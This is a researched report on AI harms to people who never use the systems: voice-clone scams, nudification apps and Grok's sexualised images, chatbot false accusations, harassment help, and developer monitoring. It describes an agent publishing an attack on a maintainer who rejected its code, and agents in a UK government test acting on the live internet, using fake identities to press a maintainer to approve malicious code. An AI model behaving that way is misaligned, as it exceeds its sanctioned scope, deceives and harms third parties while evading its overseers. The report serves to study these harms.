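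During 2024, ElevenLabs began blocking clones of leading candidates in the US and UK elections. That would have stopped Carpenter, but it does nothing for the student. When Consumer Reports tested ElevenLabs in 2025, it still only had to tick a box to clone the voice of an employee who was not famous.

The protection that followed the robocall therefore did depend on prominence. It is less clear whether prominence also explains why investigators found the culprits, because the robocall differed from a family-emergency scam in other ways. Thousands of people received the same recording, so copies survived, and both Carpenter and Kramer talked to reporters. Lea's case suggests that a famous victim is not enough, since the model remains unknown even though the fraudsters allegedly impersonated a well-known actor. An unknown person whose voice is used once, in an unrecorded call, has neither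 Biden's fame nor the evidence available in his case.

### Where the chain can break

Consent checks come earliest, when the fraudster tries to make the clone, and they protect both the student and his grandmother. A spoken statement like Descript's is clearly better than a tick-box, but some people clone their voices from old recordings after losing the ability to speak, and they can't record one. The larger weakness is that every provider has to take part, because a fraudster needs only one lax service, or an open-weight model that he can run on his own computer without any check.

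Carrier blocking takes effect when the fraudster places the call. Attestation can expose a false number, and blocking suits mass campaigns such as Kramer's, in which one source makes thousands of calls. Blocking is much less useful against a single call from a number the fraudster is entitled to use, because attestation verifies the number, not the voice. The FCC's ruling on artificial voices is also of limited use, because someone already committing fraud is unlikely to ask for the consent it requires. Carriers could in theory scan calls for synthetic speech, but Barrington and colleagues say that detection during a live call remains technically difficult and that monitoring every line would raise privacy concerns.

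Banks can intervene even if nobody realises AI was involved. If the grandmother's bank held an unusual payment for a day, she would have time to phone her grandson. The closest evidence comes from the FBI's process for asking banks to freeze stolen money. In 2025 the FBI used it in 3,900 incidents, and banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. Among victims aged 60 and over, they froze about half the money. The incidents in which the FBI used this process are not typical, since they make up about four in every thousand complaints to IC3 and involved almost $300,000 each on average. The process also helps only when the victim reports quickly. A hold would delay payments for real emergencies too, and it does nothing if the grandmother hands cash to a courier.

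Banks can learn from fraud victims in a way that voice companies cannot. In March 2025 an elderly person in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account, and the FBI had it frozen. The next month a city government office in Oregon wired over $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank contacted the sending bank, which recalled the money. The Missouri victim's report protected the city office because it included an account number that the receiving bank could look up.

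A watermark, a signal that the software hides in the audio, could in principle identify the company or even the account that made a cloned voice. It would not stop the grandmother from paying, because she cannot hear it. But if she had a recording, the police would know which company to ask, and the company could close the account and examine how its owner had passed the consent check. Bhatti and colleagues caution that such techniques typically assume deployment across a whole system. Someone has to embed the signal and someone has to check for it, and it has to survive the phone line. The victim also needs to have recorded the call, which few people would think to do while a grandchild seems to be begging for help.

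## Sexual images made without consent

Nudification means using AI to alter a picture of a real person so that the person appears undressed. The victim often posted the original picture herself, as with the recordings used to clone voices. A phone scam works only if somebody answers, and the victim usually discovers the fraud soon after losing the money. By contrast, a man who uses AI to undress a colleague in her holiday photo never has to contact her, and other people may see the result long before she does.

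Who could stop someone from making these images depends largely on the tool they use. It might be a general image editor, a service built to make people in photos appear nude, or a model that runs on their own computer.

### What each developer can see and change

The developer of a general image tool normally runs it on its own servers, so it receives the photo and the written request and can check the finished picture before the user sees it. It cannot tell whether the person in the photo consented, but it often doesn't need to, because a request to undress someone is easy to recognise, unlike a plea for bail money in a cloned voice. The developer can train the model to refuse such requests or block finished pictures that contain nudity. Either change applies to all users at once, but would also inconvenience people with innocent reasons, such as a woman who wants to edit her own beach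 photos.

Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores* describes a working paper by researchers at Cornell and Georgetown, who tested 155 apps that replace a face in one photo with a face from another. The apps are advertised as harmless fun, but 109 of them could produce nude images of people without their consent. Another 16 blocked some attempts and allowed others. The remaining 30 produced no such images, which suggests that developers can prevent them, although some of these apps may have been incapable of producing them.

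A dedicated nudification service sells the sexual images that other developers try to block. Its developer sees the same photo and request that they would, but has no commercial reason to refuse. User feedback may make the harm worse, because customers who complain about unconvincing images show the developer what to improve.

According to 444.hu's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies online harm, identified 181 nudification sites that together drew an average of more than 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. A person who visits several sites may be counted more than once, and many visitors may never upload a photo, so the figure is a better measure of interest than of the number of victims.

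When a European Union ban on nudification services took effect in December 2026, Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier Ban* (2026) reported that the researchers Benjamin Shultz and Alexios Mantzarlis had tested the ten most popular sites. They uploaded an AI-generated picture of a woman, so no real person was exposed. Eight sites removed items of her clothing, and six undressed her completely without asking for payment. The only safeguard they found was a box that users tick to confirm they have consent. Consumer Reports found much the same safeguard at four voice-cloning companies. A voice-cloning company could adopt a stricter check and still sell to people who narrate their own videos, but a nudification service that verified consent would probably lose most of its customers.

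The third possibility is that the man uses an open-weight model. Once he has downloaded it, the developer doesn't see the photo or the result, and releasing a corrected version doesn't change the copy on his computer. The developer's best opportunity to prevent this is before release, when it can keep sexual images out of the training data, but someone else can still train the model on such images and share the altered version.

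After release, the sites that host these models have more control than the developers. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, prohibits sexual deepfakes made without explicit consent or used for harassment. WIRED reports that some pages promoting nudification services disappeared after its reporters contacted the company, though it is unclear whether that was why. Removing a page prevents new downloads from it but leaves existing copies working. Nobody can count the images people make with those copies, because there is no outside record of an image until someone shares it. The figures in the rest of this section therefore leave out most private use of open-weight models.

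### Why the person depicted may never know

Whether a victim finds out about a picture depends partly on why someone made it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) analysed requests for sexual deepfakes and the discussions around them. It identified sexual gratification and voyeurism as motives, but considered control and power more fundamental. Women were disproportionately the targets, and a common aim was to humiliate the person by posting the picture publicly.

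A man who makes a sexual image of a colleague to humiliate her has to show it to other people, and one of them may tell her. If he wants it only for himself, he has a strong reason to keep it secret. An intermediate case is an image that circulates, perhaps for months, in a group chat that she is not in.

If she does see the picture, she has better evidence than the grandmother who received an unrecorded call. She can show it to the police or ask a platform to remove it. But she usually can't tell from the picture which tool produced it, so she doesn't know which developer to contact. A developer that heard from her could search its records for the original photo, if it had kept them.

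Children may be even less likely to find out. Ars Technica's *This is the AI men actually use* (2026) reports that the Tech Transparency Project, a non-profit that investigates technology companies, found 332 advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that contained AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Most of the advertisements promoted AI apps. Some used photos of real children, including a press photo of a young member of a European royal family and pictures from a preteen girl's popular Instagram profile. The investigators recognised these children by matching the advertisements to the original photos. This would be much harder for a child whose pictures are not widely known, and the child's parents are unlikely to see an advertisement aimed at people looking for such apps.

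Surveys can reach victims who never complained to anyone, but not those who don't know the picture exists. Chad Steel, a digital forensics researcher at George Mason University, led a survey of 557 American teenagers. According to Claims Journal's *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI ‘Nudify’ Ads from China, NGO Says* (2026), more than a third said they had been victims of nudification tools, and over half had made such an image. The second figure includes teenagers who altered pictures of themselves, so it does not mean that half had victimised somebody else. One survey of this size cannot establish the national rate, but it suggests that nudification is far from rare among teenagers.

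### Advertisements and app stores

Nudification services have little reason to change on their own, so much of the effort to stop them aims to cut them off from customers. The companies that carry their advertisements and distribute their apps have rules against them, but these have been difficult to enforce, partly because the services disguise themselves.

In early September 2026, AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates AI and online platforms, found a network of more than 400 apps and websites that looked like ordinary AI tools. One of the apps, Viefur, let users add a Hawaiian shirt to a photo of their cat, but its developers had also hidden a tool in it for making pornographic videos from photos of real people (Loupia, 2026, *Des applications IA cachaient des outils de deepfakes sexuels sur l’App Store*).

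International Business Times' *Hundreds of Innocent-Looking AI Apps Secretly Hid Sexual Deepfake Tools* reports that the apps stayed in the stores by changing what they displayed according to a person's language, location and device. Installing an app after tapping an advertisement for sexual deepfakes on Facebook or Instagram appeared to be one trigger for the hidden tool. An app-store reviewer who had not come through an advertisement could therefore see only the pet editor. Users bought credits for the hidden tool through Apple's and Google's payment systems.

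The researchers found 27 of the apps on Google Play, with more than 350,000 downloads in total. WIRED published the findings in November. Google had removed most of the 27 apps before WIRED asked about them. Apple removed 19 apps after WIRED contacted it, and said they had changed after passing review. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and 15,000 pages. But at one point the network was registering about 30 new app websites a week, so the companies would have had to find new apps as fast as they removed old ones.

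Disguise does not explain every failure, because Meta also ran advertisements from sources it had already banned or been told about. According to Loupia, Meta had banned the network's operator from advertising in 2025, yet its advertisements continued. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* found a similar pattern across many services. It identified 11,336 advertisements between February and early September 2026 for websites that promised to undress people in photos. Of these, 5,909, or just over half, were for websites or publishers that someone had already reported to Meta.

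Meta eventually removed 85.7% of the 11,336 advertisements, but an advertisement can bring in customers before it is removed, and Indicator reports that these reached millions of people. There is some evidence of improvement. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* reports more than 25,000 advertisements for 2025, or about 2,100 a month, compared with roughly 1,600 a month in the later period. But both figures are minimums, because they include only the advertisements that investigators found. Meta's action against 11,600 accounts in a single network suggests that the true number may be far higher.

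Los Angeles Times' *China-linked AI ‘nudify’ ads flooded Facebook and Instagram, watchdog says* (2026) reports on a separate investigation, in which the Tech Transparency Project attributed about 7,600 of the advertisements to GatherOne, a Beijing company that is one of Meta's few advertising partners in China. Meta replied that it does not allow nudification apps and takes aggressive steps against them. GatherOne said it follows Meta's policies and was suspending new advertising accounts for such services.

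Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* reports that Meta removed many of the advertisements during the research while other accounts in the network continued advertising. It suggests that Meta tolerates violations by a valuable partner. The evidence does not prove that Meta did so deliberately, since it may have failed to connect the accounts. But all of these accounts named GatherOne as the advertiser and payer, so the connection should not have been hard to make.

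App stores have also responded by removing individual apps once outsiders point them out. The Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* identified apps with nudification features that people had downloaded 483 million times in total. Many people may have downloaded them for other purposes, so the total is a poor measure of how many nude images were made. The stores listed 31 of the apps as suitable for minors. After the report, Apple removed 15 apps and Google seven. Google said it investigates violations when people report them, which leaves much of the searching to journalists and campaigners.

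Even perfect enforcement would leave other routes to nudification services open. Steel points out that many teenagers already know how to reach these services through messaging apps or directly on the web, so removing advertisements and apps may have limited effect. Removal could still make a difference to people who would never have looked for such a service without seeing an advertisement.

### Grok on X

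The best-measured case of nudification involved Grok, a chatbot with a general-purpose image tool. Grok is made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. Anyone on X can send a request to Grok's public account, and the reply, including any images, is posted publicly.

According to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, X introduced a feature on 29 December 2025 that let users alter real photos, including by removing clothes. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), dates the surge in demand to 31 December, when Musk posted a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Users then asked Grok to undress women and children in photos or put them in sexual poses, and in many cases Grok's account posted the results publicly.

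Many of the women had accounts on X but had not used Grok's image editor. Unusually for victims of such images, they could find the picture, see which system had made it and complain in public on a network that the developer owned. "Immediately delete this," one woman wrote on 5 January about a sexualised image of herself, adding that she had not given permission.

The company had nearly all the relevant information, since it ran the model, stored the requests and hosted both the pictures and the complaints. But on 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said a surge in traffic had produced the highest engagement in the company's history. He did not mention the images, and other events may have contributed. Still, a team that judged the new feature by engagement would have had no reason to withdraw it.

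X first restricted image generation to paying users, on 8 January according to Conger and colleagues and on 9 January according to The Independent. On 14 January it announced that Grok's account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. By then several governments had begun investigations and the story was international news. The order of events does not show whether the women's complaints alone would have led X to make these changes.

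### How many images

Conger and colleagues counted the posts from Grok's account on X using data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects X posts. The account published more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. To estimate how many were sexual, the reporters analysed 525,000 images from the first week of January with two AI models. One detected women and the other classified images as sexual or not, and reviewers checked a selection of the results by hand. The reporters conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million images, were sexualised images of women.

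The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that researches online hate and disinformation, used a random sample. It examined 20,000 of about 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January, again with help from AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results, in which 12,995 of the images were sexualised. The estimate for all of Grok's images follows by simple proportion:

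(12,995 / 20,000) × 4.6 million ≈ 3.0 million

The CCDH judged that 101 of the sampled images were sexualised images of children, which gives

(101 / 20,000) × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000

These estimates are not equally precise. If the sample was random and the labels were correct, the first has a margin of error of only about 30,000 images either way at the 95% confidence level. The second rests on only 101 images, so it could reasonably be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Wrong labels add uncertainty, since software can mistake a young-looking adult for a child or a teenager for an adult. The 23,000 is therefore a central estimate, and the true number could be lower.

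The counts from the Times and the CCDH are closer than they look, because the CCDH included men and children and the Times counted only women. Conger and colleagues report that both estimates put sexualised images of women at 1.8 million or more. The agreement matters because the CCDH is a prominent critic of X, and Musk's company sued the CCDH over earlier research. A court dismissed that suit, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. Two separate analyses are more convincing than one, although both used AI to classify the images and could share some of its mistakes.

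Neither organisation measured consent. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the CCDH cautioned that it had not examined the original photos or the prompts. The CCDH counted any image of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, a definition that would cover the bikini picture Musk posted of himself. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) nevertheless describes all 3 million images as non-consensual. The complaints leave little doubt that many were, but nobody knows what share. This uncertainty does not apply to the images of children, because children cannot consent.

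The broad definition also affects comparisons with older sites. Conger and colleagues note that Mr. Deepfakes, once among the largest forums for sexual fakes of real people, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok posted more images than that on a typical day in early January. But the forum hosted sexual videos, while many of Grok's images showed people in bikinis, so the numbers are a better measure of how quickly the material spread than of how severe it was.

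### What the restrictions changed

*AI-Generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026) measured Grok's output before and after X began restricting it. In a sample of 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, about half showed people in minimal attire, mostly women. By 13–14 January the share had fallen below 10%.

The timing makes it difficult to say which restriction worked. The second measurement took place no later than 14 January, the day X announced its block on revealing clothing, so the fall shows little about that block's effect. The earlier limit to paying users greatly reduced the number of images, but having fewer users would not by itself reduce the share in minimal attire. Paying users might have asked for different things, the fashion for bikini requests might have faded, or X might have added safeguards before announcing them. AI Forensics considers the fall a sign that X had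 introduced some safeguards, which seems likely given how large the fall was.

The block was narrow. In the week after X announced it, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A rule about types of clothing is easy to explain and test, but a user who wants to humiliate someone can ask for whatever the rule leaves out. A broader rule against sexualising real people would cover more of these requests but would also lead to more mistakes with ordinary fashion and sports photos.

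Changing the generator also did not remove pictures that were already public. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. One was a girl's before-school selfie, which someone had used Grok to alter so that she appeared in a bikini. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the direct link could still see the image. When OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, the next user got a better answer, but each of Grok's pictures had to be removed separately.

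OpenAI had begun that rollback four days after it started to release the update. X imposed the paid limit about 11 days after introducing the editing feature, and announced the block on revealing clothing after 16 days. Two cases at different companies are too few to establish that companies always correct faults affecting users faster. At the average rate found by the Times, Grok posted about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, so acting three days earlier might have prevented around 600,000.

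The restrictions also applied only to Grok's public account on X. When Conger and colleagues published their investigation on 22 January, people could still generate sexual content privately in Grok's app and on its website. AI Forensics found that the app and website produced far more explicit images than the account on X had, including full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January it was still finding Grok-generated material that appeared to show minors. It reported this material to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French organisation with official status for flagging illegal content.

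Nobody has measured how many users moved from the public account to the app or website. The researchers' counts would no longer include anyone who moved, because Grok does not automatically publish what people make there. The woman in the photo would no longer see a public reply containing her picture, and unless the user shared the image, only he and xAI could know it existed.

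## False accusations and harassment by chatbots and agents

A chatbot can invent a crime and attribute it to a real person in an answer that only one user sees, which can make the accusation as hard for that person to discover as a private sexual image. Chatbots can also help people harass someone they know. More recently, AI agents, which use their own accounts and tools to carry out multi-step tasks, have targeted people, apparently without being told to.

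### Invented accusations

Silicon UK reports that in August 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT replied that he was the father of two boys found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim, and that he was serving 21 years for killing them. The story was false, but ChatGPT correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. A neighbour who recognised those details might reasonably have believed the rest.

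Holmen found the accusation only because he looked himself up. If an employer had asked the same question, Holmen would have been a non-user, and the employer might have given the answer a thumbs-up for being clear and detailed. It is not known whether anyone else received a similar answer.

noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) describes the complaint that noyb, a European privacy group, filed on Holmen's behalf with Norway's data protection authority in March 2025. Other people have sued developers over such answers, but noyb relied on the European Union's data protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and fine-tune the model, meaning train it further, so that it no longer produced such results. It also suggested a fine.

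### Blocking, search and removal

A chatbot without search writes an answer about Holmen piece by piece, using patterns stored in its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), instead of looking him up in a file. The false story may not have existed before ChatGPT wrote it, so there may be no single false record for OpenAI to delete. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* notes that it is unclear how the answer came about.

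One remedy is to block the false answer. When noyb complained in April 2024 about a public figure's incorrect date of birth, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the data but could block it on certain prompts. Blocking does not change the model, so a filter that looks for a name may miss a question that identifies the person by job and home town. Such a filter may also suppress true statements about the person, or answers about other people with the same name.

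With search, the model can read web pages before it answers. OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that Holmen's complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that had since gained online search, and noyb confirms that ChatGPT stopped calling him a murderer. Search protects him better than a filter does, but only when it runs and finds something useful. The model could still produce the accusation in a product without search. Holmen is also an easy case now because a search for his name finds news about the complaint, while most private people have no such coverage for the model to find.

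Removal would mean changing the parameters until the model no longer tends to produce the accusation. According to noyb, nobody can be sure of this unless OpenAI retrains the whole model. A developer could at least test for it by switching off search and filters and asking about Holmen many times, since a chatbot's answers vary. If the model repeats the accusation in a fraction q of its answers, then

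probability that n independent tests all miss it = (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 1%, a developer that asks 100 times still has a 37% chance of missing the accusation. It would need to ask about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. One answer without the accusation is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot won't make it, whether the developer or Holmen asks.

If nobody complains about a false accusation, the developer can notice it only by recognising that the answer concerns a real person and is false, and user ratings don't show either. But the developer could sample answers that accuse named people of crimes and check whether any source supports them. A serious accusation with no source deserves attention even if nobody can prove it false.

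### Harassment with a chatbot's help

In April 2026 a woman using the pseudonym Doe sued OpenAI. She alleges that her former boyfriend used GPT-4o to write false reports in a clinical style that portrayed her as psychologically defective, abusive and dangerous. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he allegedly sent the documents to her friends, family, colleagues and clients. Doe argues that without GPT-4o he could not have produced so many so quickly, or made them look so authoritative.

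A chatbot can also encourage someone's fixation on other people. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the 'Haters,' Indictment Says* describes the indictment of a Pittsburgh man accused of harassing 11 women in more than five states. He allegedly treated ChatGPT as his "therapist" and "best friend", and it encouraged him to continue a podcast that contained threats. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) report on a lawsuit over the death of a woman whose son killed her. Lawyers describe her as a third party who never used ChatGPT and did not know it was telling him she was a threat.

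These are allegations, and they do not establish how the men would have behaved without a chatbot. They do show what a developer would need to observe to detect such harassment. If Doe's account is correct, OpenAI's systems held the text of the reports, but her friends and clients received them outside those systems. A single request for a psychological profile might come from a worried partner or a novelist. A long series of hostile reports about the same woman is more suspicious, although a stalking victim using ChatGPT to document her stalker's behavior could produce a similar pattern.

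The target can supply the missing information. Doe says she sent OpenAI evidence of the abuse in November 2025. Futurism's *Stalker's Best Friend* reports that the company allegedly called it "extremely serious and troubling", promised to look into it and did not follow up. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that in April a judge temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked.

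### How often chatbots refuse

Developers can prevent some of this harm by making their chatbots refuse abusive requests. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) tested six chatbots in December 2025. Each prompt asked for a message in which someone justifies his digital abuse of a woman. The researchers combined five kinds of relationship, four kinds of abuse, four histories of consent and four levels of resistance by the victim into 320 scenarios. They worded each scenario in five ways, so every chatbot received 1,600 prompts.

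Mistral Small, DeepSeek Chat, Qwen 3 Next and Gemini 3 Flash each refused fewer than 1% of the prompts, and Mistral Small refused none. ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 96.6%. Lyu and colleagues counted an answer as a failure if it contained the requested message, even with a warning attached. Excluding answers with warnings lowers Claude's failure rate from 3.4% to 0.7%.

The two stricter systems failed more often when the victim was the user's partner. ChatGPT wrote the message in 3.4% of cases involving a stranger, 15.3% involving a spouse or live-in partner and 19.1% involving another long-term partner. To check that the relationship made the difference, the researchers wrote 300 pairs of prompts that were identical except for a description such as "my wife" or "a stranger". When the victim was described as a partner, ChatGPT complied 4.4 times as often and Claude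 10.8 times as often. A safety test in which all the victims were strangers would have missed most of these failures.

Lyu and colleagues also tested a short preamble that described the request as subject to a European directive on violence against women. With it, all six systems refused almost every request, which suggests that the permissive ones could detect the abuse but did not refuse on that basis. The experiment included no harmless requests, so it does not show whether the preamble would block those too.

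When the researchers told a chatbot that its answer was harmful, it agreed every time, but this had little effect on later conversations. When they submitted the same prompts in new conversations that day, ChatGPT again complied with 137 of 142 and Claude with 52 of 54. A week later, ChatGPT complied with 140 and Claude with all 54. Objecting changed only the current conversation, so a user who does so may believe she has reported a fault when she has not corrected anything.

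The study is a preprint that has not passed peer review, and developers have since released newer models. It also measured only whether systems would write a justification of abuse, so it does not show whether anyone used one against a real person.

### Judging someone who is absent

A user may describe a quarrel and ask who is right, without requesting anything abusive. The chatbot then has only the user's side. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that might distort users' beliefs, moral judgments or actions. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

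In a study of 7,883 conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's moral judgments, the most common subject was another person in the user's life. In some of the severe cases, Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", or divided the blame for a dispute into percentages. Users rarely disagreed, and some used Claude's descriptions to justify increasingly aggressive behaviour towards neighbours or relatives.

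Severe cases of any kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up, whether the risk concerned beliefs, moral judgments or actions. Users who rate conversations may not be typical, and some of Claude's harsh verdicts may have been right, because some users were probably describing real abuse. The researchers measured the risk to the user and had no account from the people Claude judged.

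The experiments on sycophancy by Cheng and colleagues provide better evidence that one-sided support from a chatbot can affect the other person in a conflict, although the effects were smaller when participants discussed their own conflicts in live conversations than when they considered hypothetical scenarios. Participants' certainty that they were right rose by 1.04 points in the live conversations, compared with 2.04 in the scenarios, and their willingness to repair the relationship fell by 0.49 points, compared with 1.45. Studies that rely on invented quarrels may therefore exaggerate the harm.

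A developer usually can't find out who was right in a user's quarrel, but it can still test whether a chatbot favors whoever is describing it. It could write the same dispute from each person's point of view and submit each version in a separate conversation. A chatbot that tells both narrators they are entirely in the right must be wrong at least once. User ratings would not reveal the error, because both narrators might be pleased.

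### An agent's attack on a volunteer

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The project requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and he had reserved this task for beginners. The agent responded by publishing an 1,100-word attack on him. Shambaugh describes this in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

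The attack persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw supported the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. His estimate is informal and he was the target, but it suggests that readers who saw only the agent's version could easily believe it.

It is less certain that the agent acted on its own. Shambaugh found that it had been active day and night for 59 hours and had published the post eight hours into that period. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but someone could still have told it beforehand to retaliate. The agent's anonymous operator later came forward and called the project a "social experiment". According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he denied requesting the post or reading it before publication. He had an obvious reason to deny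 this, although Shambaugh believes him. His written instructions told the agent to have strong opinions and not to back down, but did not tell it to attack anyone.

The operator had rotated between models from several developers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Any one developer might have seen a request to write a blog post, but not the dispute that led to it or the reaction that followed. To notice the harm, a developer would have had to work out that the post was published and that its target was real.

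The operator, who was the user here, was in a better position to notice the harm. But he says he gave the agent very little guidance, and when it reported negative feedback, he told it to act more professionally. The agent ran for another six days after publishing the attack. Shambaugh noticed the harm quickly but didn't know whom to contact.

Ars Technica covered the story and attributed quotations to Shambaugh that AI had invented. Shambaugh said publicly that he had never written them. The publication withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised. The quotations were also a chatbot's false statements about a named person, but this time an identifiable publisher with a reputation to protect had printed them.

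### Fake identities in a government test

An agent targeted a second maintainer during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 attempts by agents to solve cybersecurity challenges in July 2026. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a real maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

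Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the unsanctioned actions, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. This does not imply that Mythos 5 would act this way in about a fifth of ordinary tasks, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and errors in some prompts made the challenge seem impossible by legitimate means. Later agents also found and used material that earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

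AISI is unsure how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The agent's understanding made little practical difference to the maintainer, because the request to approve malicious code was real.

AISI ran the agents on its own systems and could read what they had done, yet the activity lasted from 25 to 28 July before anyone there noticed. The alert came from general security monitoring, which detected unusual data leaving a test machine, rather than from a check on whom the agents were contacting. AISI then stopped the runs within an hour and later worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to notify the users involved. It is now introducing monitoring that can block such actions as they happen. This monitoring needs to cover messages to outsiders, because a maintainer who receives messages from fake identities cannot tell that they come from a government test.

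## What developers learn from monitoring and whom they tell

Developers who monitor for abuse can find a harmful user before any victim complains. The Star's *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has banned ChatGPT accounts linked to romance scammers and to a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. Some of the users had posed as law firms or a dating agency.

AI companies can therefore detect some harms to non-users. But closing a scammer's account does not warn a woman in Lea's position, who may still be writing to him. Whether monitoring protects her depends on what the company does with its findings.

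### From a flag to a police referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles possible violence. Automated systems, including classifiers that sort text into categories such as threats, scan what users write and how they behave. Trained staff then read each flagged conversation in context, along with any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ask for a closer review or decide that the user broke the rules, in which case OpenAI aims to close the account immediately. The company investigates a small number of cases further and notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

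Errors can occur at every step. A classifier may flag a novelist, or miss someone who spreads his questions over many conversations. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says in *The chatbot murder guide* (Grenada Chronicle, 2026, republished from Al Jazeera) that current models cannot reliably distinguish a hypothetical conversation from one likely to lead to harm. Human reviewers see more context, but they normally cannot tell whether the user owns a gun or whether the police have been to his home. Even a justified ban can fail, because the user can open another account or switch to an open-weight model that nobody monitors.

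OpenAI lets users appeal bans, so they can challenge some of these errors. But when a reviewer dismisses a flag about a violent user, the person that user intends to hurt can't challenge the decision because she doesn't know about it.

The police can also ask the company for data about a user, but they must already suspect that person. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) discloses user data in response to valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests between January and June 2026.

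### Why most alarms would be false

Very few users are planning to kill anyone, so even an accurate classifier would mostly flag people who are not. Suppose that a fraction p of users are planning an attack, and that the classifier flags a fraction s of them and a fraction f of everyone else. Then

share of flags that are correct = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. A classifier that flags 99% of the attackers and 0.1% of everyone else would produce 99 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones, so only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct.

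Human reviewers then confirm 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones, leaving about 89 attackers and 1,000 other people. If the company reported all of them to the police, about 11 in 12 reports would concern someone who was not planning an attack.

If the company lowered its threshold so that reviewers confirmed 95% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones, it would report five more attackers, but also 4,000 more people who were planning nothing. That is about 800 of these people for each additional attacker.

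Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on what the police do next. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that OpenAI avoids over-enforcement because unannounced police visits can be distressing and referrals raise privacy concerns. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a user to the San Francisco police over alleged threats against its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The man said he had been joking, and the police neither detained nor charged him. It can be hard to tell, even afterwards, whether a report like this was a mistake, and his denial does not prove that it was.

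However, five more attackers could kill many people, and the police could check their own records before deciding whom to visit. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the people they already worry about is planning an attack. If the classifier is equally accurate for this group, about half of its flags in the group would be correct. An AI company's reviewers can't make that comparison without police records, and the police could make it only if they received private conversations from thousands of innocent people.

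### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

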